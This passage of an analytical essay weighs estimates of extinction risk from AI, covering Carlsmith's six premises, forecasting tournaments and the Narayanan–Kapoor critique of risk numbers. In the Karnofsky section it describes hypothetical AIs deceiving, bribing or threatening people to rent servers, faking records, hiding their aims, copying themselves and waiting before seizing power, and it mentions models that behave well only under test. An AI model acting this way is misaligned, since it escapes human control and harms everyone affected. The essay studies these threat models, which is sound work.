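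Yudkowsky and Soares call it their "best guess" that a superintelligence could work out advanced nanotechnology mostly by thinking, without a long period of testing. This is a guess about laboratory work and manufacturing, so by Ballantyne's standard it needs evidence from people who do those things. Claims about war need specialist evidence too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writes that sufficiently strong AI "would presumably be able to upend nuclear deterrence". A specialist in missile submarines might agree, but would have to give reasons rather than presume it.

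Defenders can say the argument needs only the general history of technology, not details from biology or war. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who call a physically possible invention impossible have usually turned out to be wrong. They also grant that sceptics have often been right that an invention was further off than enthusiasts believed. In a conflict, the second point matters more, because every month the AI spends on experiments is a month in which people might notice and respond.

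So the argument still relies on some of the expertise it was meant to make unnecessary. Assessing it requires knowing how much of the work in biology, engineering and war can be replaced by thinking, though not how many people in the Sahara live without outside trade. It would be surprising if the answer were the same for all three fields.

### Adding up weak routes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose to a superhuman AI even if any particular plan for defeating humanity would probably fail, partly because the AI needs only one plan to work. They say that humanity would lose even if nanotechnology were impossible, and the takeover story in their book doesn't use it.

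If an AI has ten independent ways to win, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if each has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. An expert on pathogens and an expert on missiles could therefore each be right that the danger in their own field is small, and the combined danger could still be large.

However, the ten ways are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 50% chance that people discover the AI early and shut it down, defeating every plan at once, then extra plans can't raise its chance of success above 50%. A failed attempt would also make people more watchful. Yudkowsky and Soares take the principle that one success is enough from engineering, where it is clearly true, but the builders of early aircraft had no enemy who learned from each crash. An AI that attacked too soon might get only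 one try, just as Yudkowsky stresses that humanity may get only one try at aligning a dangerous AI.

An AI could wait, doing nothing suspicious for years while people gave it more money, computers and responsibility. It would then not need a brilliant plan, but its success would depend on what people chose to give it.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky describes this slower kind of takeover in detail, and his version doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines AIs that are about as good as people at any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they cooperate to overthrow humanity.

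He starts from the premise that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever owned it could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more cheaply.

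The AIs would need somewhere safe to run, because people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky suggests they might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or fake their records so that a company believed they were working on its projects. From there they could build factories, develop weapons and break into other computer systems. Most of them would behave well in the meantime, as people do before a revolution when they see no prospect of winning. Keeping the number of AIs small might not help, because one that escaped could make money and copy itself onto rented machines.

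He argues that rival AIs would not keep each other in check, as some people hope, if they sided with one another against humans. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI made the opposite assumption, expecting many AIs of differing power in a world where people had already fixed the security flaws and used up the easy ways to make money. Whether AIs would cooperate against humans is a technical question that researchers can study, but economists and security engineers are better placed to judge how much easy money or insecure software would be left.

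Karnofsky's argument makes the first link easier to accept, since it needs only human-level AI. But it doesn't include the claim that the AI's ability would overwhelm every obstacle, so most of the other links matter again. Whether the AIs gain power depends on what companies and armies entrust to them, and on how many people would take their bribes. Whether institutions stop them depends on whether the authorities would notice who was really renting the servers, and whether a government would bomb a data centre on a suspicion. Whether the AIs have the physical means depends on factories and supply chains. Even if they won, not everyone would necessarily die, because containing humanity would count as winning in Karnofsky's sense and could leave billions of people alive.

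He compares the situation to an attack over the internet by a huge population of skilled people on another planet. The comparison makes the danger easier to take seriously, but a military historian or a specialist in organised crime would have at least as much to say about such an attack as a machine learning researcher.

### Does ability carry over?

The stronger argument, in which the AI's ability is decisive, requires the AI to be superhuman in whichever fields would decide a conflict. Two results from November 2026 give conflicting evidence about how easily superhuman ability in one field spreads to others.

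On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

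Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability.

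The comparison is imperfect because Alpöge was an expert guiding the work on a single problem, while Epoch tested a range of models on tasks chosen for other reasons. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. But the difference in results has a plausible explanation apart from these factors. In mathematics, as in chess, a computer can tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded, so an AI can practise millions of times. Epoch graded its tasks by hand. If AI improves fastest where it can practise and get exact feedback, it may be slowest to improve at running a war or a secret factory, which offer very little of either.

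An AI might not need to be good at everything, however. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that people still understand some chess positions better than Stockfish, which beats them anyway and has a rating more than 800 points above the human record. In the same way, an AI with some poor skills might still win control of the future. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Epoch's results make a takeover impossible, but we can't tell from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis which skills would be enough.

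### What would settle it

Biologists could test some of this by setting the same engineering problem to teams using successive generations of AI, and counting the experiments and days each team needed to get a working result. If teams with stronger models needed steadily fewer experiments, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If the number levelled off while the models' reasoning kept improving, the delays would look like a real limit. Researchers could repeat the test in other fields to see whether the result varied.

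War games could test conflict roughly as titotal tested chess. The organisers would give the AI side the same few resources and incomplete information in every game, and see whether its win rate approached 100% as more capable models played. The referees would decide whether a proposed attack would work, so they would have to include military and industrial specialists. A referee who believed that intelligence overcomes everything would rule that the AI's attacks succeeded, and the result would reflect that belief. Another test is whether new models reach Epoch's standard on kinds of work that nobody has trained them to do.

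Both sides would need to say beforehand which results would change their minds, since one side can always reply that a more intelligent AI would have succeeded. Even then, all the evidence would come from AI much weaker than the kind in dispute. Someone would have to judge how far the trends continue, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone knows enough to do that.

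## The case that no discipline can supply the number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the lack of evidence behind extinction estimates, whoever gives them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing that aliens have an 80% chance of landing on earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking for their reasons, and they think probabilities of AI extinction should be treated the same way. They had governments in mind, because a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster.

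### Three ways to ground a probability

A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a model of causes, or personal judgment alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI-caused extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have crashed. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might change the driver's estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters far more with AI, because no past invention has killed everyone, but many species that lost out to a more capable one have died out. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss comparisons like these because they don't show whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class, so the difference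 between insuring drivers and predicting extinction from AI is one of degree.

A causal model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation of how much computing power human-level AI would need, usually based on the assumption that the AI would need about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported than anything in the asteroid model, and even if it were true, we wouldn't know whether people would lose control of the AI.

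Splitting extinction into six links doesn't get round this. The multiplication is sound, but somebody still has to supply the six probabilities.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the XPT's forecasters gave and found speculation that anyone might produce, such as an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. A forecaster who can't justify a number can still ask people to trust it because earlier forecasts turned out well. The argument therefore depends on whether a good record on ordinary questions is evidence of skill at forecasting extinction from AI.

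### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose two forecasters assess the same list of unlikely events. One assigns each event a 1% probability, and the other assigns each 0.1%. For simplicity, assume that the events are independent and that one forecaster is exactly right.

After 100 questions, a forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance expects one to have happened. If none has, that is only weak evidence against 1%, because it would occur 37% of the time even if 1% were correct. After 630 questions, this forecaster expects about six events, while a forecaster who says 0.1% expects fewer than one. A judge who then chose 1% if at least three events had happened, and 0.1% otherwise, would be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever forecaster was right. Telling 1% from 0.1% therefore takes about 630 resolved questions, and telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes about ten times as many.

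Those 630 questions all have to concern very unlikely events, and an ordinary track record contains few of these. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. The probabilities in their questions range evenly from 0 to 100%, so G's minimum affects only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

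They used the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A minimum of ε affects a fraction ε of the questions and worsens G's score by an average of about ε on each of those, or about ε² per question overall. Luck makes an average over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). For the difference to be distinguishable from luck, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. With the Brier score, which squares the forecaster's error, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion for the same ε.

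These figures are enormous partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would tie on 99% of them and much of the luck would cancel out, so roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, which is not far from the 630 in the simpler example. So Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they call this kind of overestimate "empirically undetectable", since someone with enough rare-event questions could detect it.

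But the questions would also have to be relevant. A forecaster who did well on a thousand unlikely coups and bank failures would have shown skill at predicting those events, but not necessarily at predicting human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster announcing, without evidence, that aliens are about to land, which would probably make us think less of the forecaster.

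Forecasters can't build a track record on AI-caused extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much of the research on superforecasters, made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome precisely, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford (2026) says in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. Tetlock now also works on a project that forecasts smaller AI disasters, which would leave people alive to check the forecasts.

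### When to trust an expert's hunch

Experts are sometimes right even when they can't explain their judgment. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, though at first they couldn't say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) tried to work out when such hunches deserve trust. Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein for studying fire commanders whose intuition worked. They mostly agreed, although they had expected not to.

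Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses met both. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either. Tetlock found that experienced experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

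The six links do unevenly on this test.

| Link | Regular environment? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds advanced AI | Partly, while current trends last | Yes for the next model, no for superintelligence |
| The AI pursues harmful ends | Partly, if later models resemble current ones | Yes for current models, unless they hide their aims |
| The AI gains power | Weakly, since it depends on many people's decisions | Some, as companies and armies adopt AI |
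| Institutions fail to stop it | Hardly, over decades | Slow, and only from smaller incidents |
| It has the physical means | Yes for known biology and physics, no for unknown weapons | Yes in a laboratory, no on a global scale |
| Everyone dies | Partly, for food, disease and isolation | None |

AI specialists do best on the first two links, but mainly for models that already exist. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing fraud. This unevenness also encourages overconfidence, because people who are used to being right about one task may feel just as sure about a similar one. An alignment researcher who finds out every week whether a guess about a model was right may feel as sure of a guess about human extinction.

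Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Developers could likewise learn a false lesson from a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

War is a less obvious case. Kahneman and Klein say people can develop skill at it despite great uncertainty, as in poker. A general's hunch about a battle may therefore be worth something, though generals have learned from fighting other people, not AI.

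The two conditions apply only to intuition. Astronomers don't need practice with impacts that could end civilisation, which they have never had, because they can calculate. Likewise, an epidemiologist could measure how long a virus survives in the air without having seen an extinction. The conditions matter most for questions on which people have only a hunch, such as how governments will behave in thirty years.

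### Doing without the number

Narayanan and Kapoor take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that a cost-benefit calculation needs more than a probability. The effects of each policy are also uncertain, sometimes even in direction, and people disagree about how bad each outcome would be. So agreeing on the probability of extinction wouldn't settle what to do.

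Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and research into how criminals actually use AI, which is still poorly understood. Both sides can support policies like these, but others force a choice. Letting anyone download powerful models would spread the means of defence if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such divisive policies cautiously for now, while being ready to change course.

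Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be much use. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfect, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 10% would still have to find out whether the danger came mostly from laboratories, armies or data centres.

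### Deciding without one

But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to act, and its actions imply something about the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would prevent half of the extinctions that AI would otherwise cause. If the government counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 units, the rule is worth its cost when the probability of extinction is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule purely on cost is acting as though the probability were below that. To make this decision, it only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.2%.

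Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that cost isn't the only consideration. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it might turn down the rule even if officials privately thought the risk was 1%. They also compare some of these calculations to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. Similarly, if extinction counts as a large enough loss, even a tiny probability of it will justify almost any restriction.

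Still, their own advice depends on a view of the risks. The 2024 essay urges governments not to restrict AI development and predicts that restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about that prediction either, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

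People in forecasting, including at the prediction site Metaculus, defend even rough numbers because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and a number makes it easier to see when opinion shifts. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine within about a year. Their figure reached 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while news outlets were still contradicting each other, and Russia invaded on February 24. This record supports putting numbers on the chance of war, but it is weaker support for doing the same with AI-caused extinction, because wars have many precedents and the forecasters learned the outcome within weeks.

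Evidence about AI extinction may not bring opinions together in the same way. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, uses Bayes' rule to explain why. Under this rule, people should adjust their odds according to how much better one theory predicts the evidence than its rival does. One person might start at 10% and another at 0.1%. If a year without disaster is about equally likely under both their theories, it should barely change either estimate, and the two could stay a hundredfold apart for decades. News can even push them in opposite directions. If a model discovers many security flaws, one person might take it as a sign that AI is slipping out of control, and the other as the warning that will finally make governments act.

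The essay goes too far in treating all evidence before a catastrophe as uninformative. A theory that capable models will deceive their developers predicts different test results from a theory that they won't, and researchers can run those tests now. But that evidence concerns the second link, and the two people might disagree mainly about the fourth.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the numbers on more basic grounds in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that giving a probability doesn't mean claiming expertise. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, even though we know much more about the fair one. Someone who knew nothing about AI should also give extinction a 50% chance. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they do know something, such as that new technologies don't usually destroy the world.

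The 50% depends on counting only two outcomes. Someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good outcome would give each a third. But Alexander is right that anyone who calls the risk negligible is relying on some information, and that it is fair to ask what that information is. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that people may assign probabilities to unique events, but they deny that the probabilities for AI extinction are good enough to base policy on.

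Hinton seems to accept both sides of this argument. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to *“AI教父”辛顿*, an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), he also said that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%. These remarks are hard to reconcile. You can rule out some numbers without knowing the right one, but ruling them out also takes evidence, and the superforecasters' median was below 1%.

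Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Most people would refuse at 1% as well, so Hinton doesn't need an exact figure, but he does need some reason to think that AI is much riskier than the buses people board every day, whose chance of a fatal crash is minute. People would also lose much more by giving up AI than by waiting for another bus.

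### No experts, or the wrong ones?

Gold's complaint leaves open the possibility that some other person or group has the expertise that AI specialists lack. If there are no experts, the superforecasters' 0.38% has no more authority than Hubinger's 10%. A critic who considers such numbers worthless can't use the lower one to refute the higher one. Shendruk, who used Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against Hubinger, applied it consistently when she wrote that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

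Narayanan and Kapoor are less consistent. They write that no forecaster's hunches about AI extinction are more credible than anyone else's, but also that if we trust any of the estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. Yet by their own argument, success on ordinary questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction. They also list reasons why estimates might be too high and deliberately leave out reasons why they might be too low. One reason they give is that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They justify the omission by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is small.

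The argument that no discipline can supply the number is most convincing about superintelligence and loss of control, where there are no past cases or reliable models. It is weaker for steps toward extinction that specialists can measure. For example, an epidemiologist may know a good deal about whether a given virus could kill everyone, even if they can't say how likely AI is to do so.

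## How much of the estimate rests on non-technical links

Defenders of the three positions disagree about facts as well as principles. To choose between the positions, it would help to know how much of the estimate depends on the non-technical links, how well AI specialists forecast AI itself, and whether specialists in politics, war, biology or industry could improve on the AI specialists' guesses about the rest. The first can be calculated from the separate figures that several groups of forecasters have published for different parts of the chain.

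### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known chain while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. These systems would beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

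Carlsmith gives each of six premises a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true. A dozen outside reviewers gave their own figures for most of the premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. The table shows their medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Range among reviewers | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
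| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% | Machine learning, economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% to 100% | Economics, machine learning |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 90% | Alignment research |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% | Alignment research, regulation |
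| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | Under 1% to 95% | Political science, security studies, engineering |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 100% | Ethics |

(The range for the sixth premise leaves out one reviewer who may have misread it.)

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5%. The last column is only a rough guide, because his reasons often draw on more than one field. On the third premise, he expects regulation, liability and public backlash to discourage companies from releasing AI they can't vouch for. On the fourth, he is pessimistic about international coordination and cites climate change. So politics affects his estimate as early as the third premise, even though alignment researchers are the obvious people to ask about it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates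 his premises as narrower claims and puts the last two under a separate heading, as the "existential consequences" of AI that seeks power.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises multiply to 12.8%, so if they stay the same, the total is 12.8% of whatever probability one gives the fifth. If the fifth is 4%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, the total is about 0.5%. If it is 90%, the total is about 12%. A person could move from the lower total to the higher one without changing any of their views on machine learning, if they lost confidence in the people who would have to stop the AI.

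But the same is true of any premise. Carlsmith also gave the third premise 40%, so moving it from 4% to 90% would have the same effect. A link is important to the extent that well-informed people differ about it.

Carlsmith's own figures aren't very stable. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. To get that increase from the fifth premise alone, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to at least 78%.

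Carlsmith's chain also ends in disempowerment, so it doesn't give a probability of extinction. He mentions that an AI might take power by killing everyone, but he thinks it could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. An extinction estimate would replace the sixth premise, which is an ethical judgment, with the chance that everyone dies after humanity loses control. If that chance were 50%, his figures would give about 2.7%.

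### Where other people's figures differ

The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They disagree most about the third and fifth premises, though much of that disagreement comes from two very sceptical reviewers. The other ten disagree most about whether such AI will be feasible by 2070 (10% to 90%) and whether it will do a trillion dollars of damage (10% to 95%). So these reviewers, who include AI safety researchers and philosophers, disagree about the technology at least as much as about how society would cope.

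On the fifth premise, they argued mostly about politics. One reviewer wrote that human society already consists of badly behaved agents who keep each other in check, and gave China as an example of a powerful one. AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave this premise 95%, doubted that civilisation would respond adequately.

The superforecasters' answers show a much clearer pattern. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous AI, but far more optimistic about what would happen next. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The fifth premise accounts for a factor of eight in that fiftyfold difference, and the fourth and sixth for a little under three each.

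This is good evidence that the non-technical links can determine the estimate, though not all of the fiftyfold difference is non-technical. A forecaster could give the fourth premise a low figure for a non-technical reason, such as trust in regulators, or for a technical one, such as expecting unsafe AI to be too limited to do much damage. The sixth premise depends on whether a future run by AI could be a good one, and skill at forecasting elections helps little with that question. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reasons and changed his own view only somewhat.

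### Supposing the technology arrives

Another way to locate the disagreement is to ask people to assume that the technology exists. When the XPT's follow-up survey asked AI specialists and superforecasters to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the gap between their estimates narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold. If the two groups had disagreed mainly about whether such AI was coming, most of the gap should have disappeared.

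The survey is weaker evidence for this than its headline figures suggest. Only 23 AI specialists answered, against 78 superforecasters. The assumption covered only the first link, so the remaining gap could still include a technical disagreement about whether the AI would pursue harmful ends. According to Hadshar, the follow-up also asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament, so some of their rise from 0.225% to 1% in the follow-up may come from the broader question.

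Other answers from the same survey show a smaller gap. When the organisers asked people to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI in a world where the economy grows by more than 15% in a year, the median estimates were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Oddly, the specialists' 3% was half the 6% they had given for artificial general intelligence, though with 23 people the difference may be noise. With artificial general intelligence by 2070 but a deadline of 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The gap there is a little over twofold, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how soon extinction would happen.

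In the institute's LEAP panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and only 5% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario assumes more progress than many sceptics would grant, yet it still leaves a 95% chance of no catastrophe by then. That 95% must come entirely from the remaining links, both technical and non-technical.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance, 70%. Both groups evidently expect most such events to kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

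In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An AI specialist might know that progress will be fast, but the effect on the risk depends on how quickly legislators, companies and armies can react, which is not a technical question.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts to find out what the two sides disagreed about. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise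 the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

By the end of the study, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

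Both groups thought powerful AI was coming. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, the sceptics gave a 90% chance of it by 2100 and the worried group 88%. But they differed 600-fold on whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by then, at 0.02% and 12%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written argument concerned four matters:

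- how soon AI would be far better than humans in every relevant field
- how common it would be for AI to have goals that lead it to kill everyone
- whether killing everyone would remain very hard
- whether society would respond adequately

AI research bears on the first two, and the others are non-technical. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group's median was 2045. Some of the sceptics' apparent confidence in governments, or in the difficulty of killing people on remote islands, may therefore come from expecting AI to stay weaker for longer. If the argument from decisive capability is right, AI specialists could resolve more of the dispute than this list suggests by showing how quickly AI will go from matching people to far surpassing them.

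One conversation shows how someone can accept most of the technical case and still give a low figure. A sceptic called Blake in the study put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake agreed that existing safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley, from the worried group, thought humanity had roughly even odds of surviving if the main alignment problems went unsolved, and couldn't see how Blake's concessions led to one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million developments nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well.

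Blake's low figure seems to have come more from a general sense that the world copes than from any particular fact about armies or epidemics. A historian might be able to say how often it has coped. But no discipline has studied how the world copes with something cleverer than people, which is the kind of gap Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides' estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, all eight worried participants who considered the question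 would lower theirs, but most of the sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all. The sceptics mostly wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI caught seeking power, while the worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment. Better alignment research could therefore reassure the worried group without changing the sceptics' estimates much.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the root disagreements in debates about existential risk from AI by type. About 40% concern causal models, or beliefs about what leads to what, while 26% concern forecasts and 19% concern facts. These categories don't match the division between technical and non-technical links, but they do suggest that people disagree more often about how a catastrophe would happen than about the facts they start from.

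### What multiplication can hide

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group in the 2023 study also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. A commenter under the institute's summary thought this might only reflect the burden of proof, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. But people worried about AI also object to multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because they think it makes the risk look too small.

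*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require the links to be independent. Each probability only has to be estimated given that all the earlier links hold, which is hard to do in practice.

Suppose there are six links, and each depends on whether governments are competent. There is a 50% chance that they are, in which case each link has a 10% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 90% chance. Someone who judges the links separately will give each one 50% and multiply them to get 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because all six links are likely to hold if governments are incompetent. After the first few links have held, a careful forecaster would give the next one nearly 90%.

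This happened in 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages at which Trump might fail. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that they can win votes, which makes the later stages easier.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls this kind of mistake the multi-stage fallacy and thinks Carlsmith may have made it. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%, and the total then depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. When Soares tested this on himself, his quick figures came to 77% for a three-premise version and 69% for all six premises, and he thought even 77% was probably too low.

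Carlsmith had foreseen some of this. He also tried the three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, he argues that some arguments do need many things to go a certain way. For example, it would be wrong to ignore that three unlikely things must happen for someone to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thinks an argument should be divided where it naturally divides, with any shared cause made a premise of its own. He suggests very fast improvement in AI and general incompetence in civilisation as possible shared causes. AI specialists could help judge how fast AI might improve, but not how competent civilisation is.

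The superforecasters' answers suggest that the effect is real. Their medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median was 1% when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability directly. Medians needn't multiply exactly, but a fivefold difference is large. The mistake is probably worst at the later premises, which require the most imagination. To judge the fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning and precaution. Someone who gives that premise 5% may be thinking of governments that have not been through such a disaster.

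If we trust their direct answer of 1% and their 42% for the first three premises, the last three together come to about 2.4%, still only a tenth of Carlsmith's 25%. Correcting for the fallacy this way reduces the disagreement about the later premises from fiftyfold to tenfold, but doesn't shift it to the technical premises.

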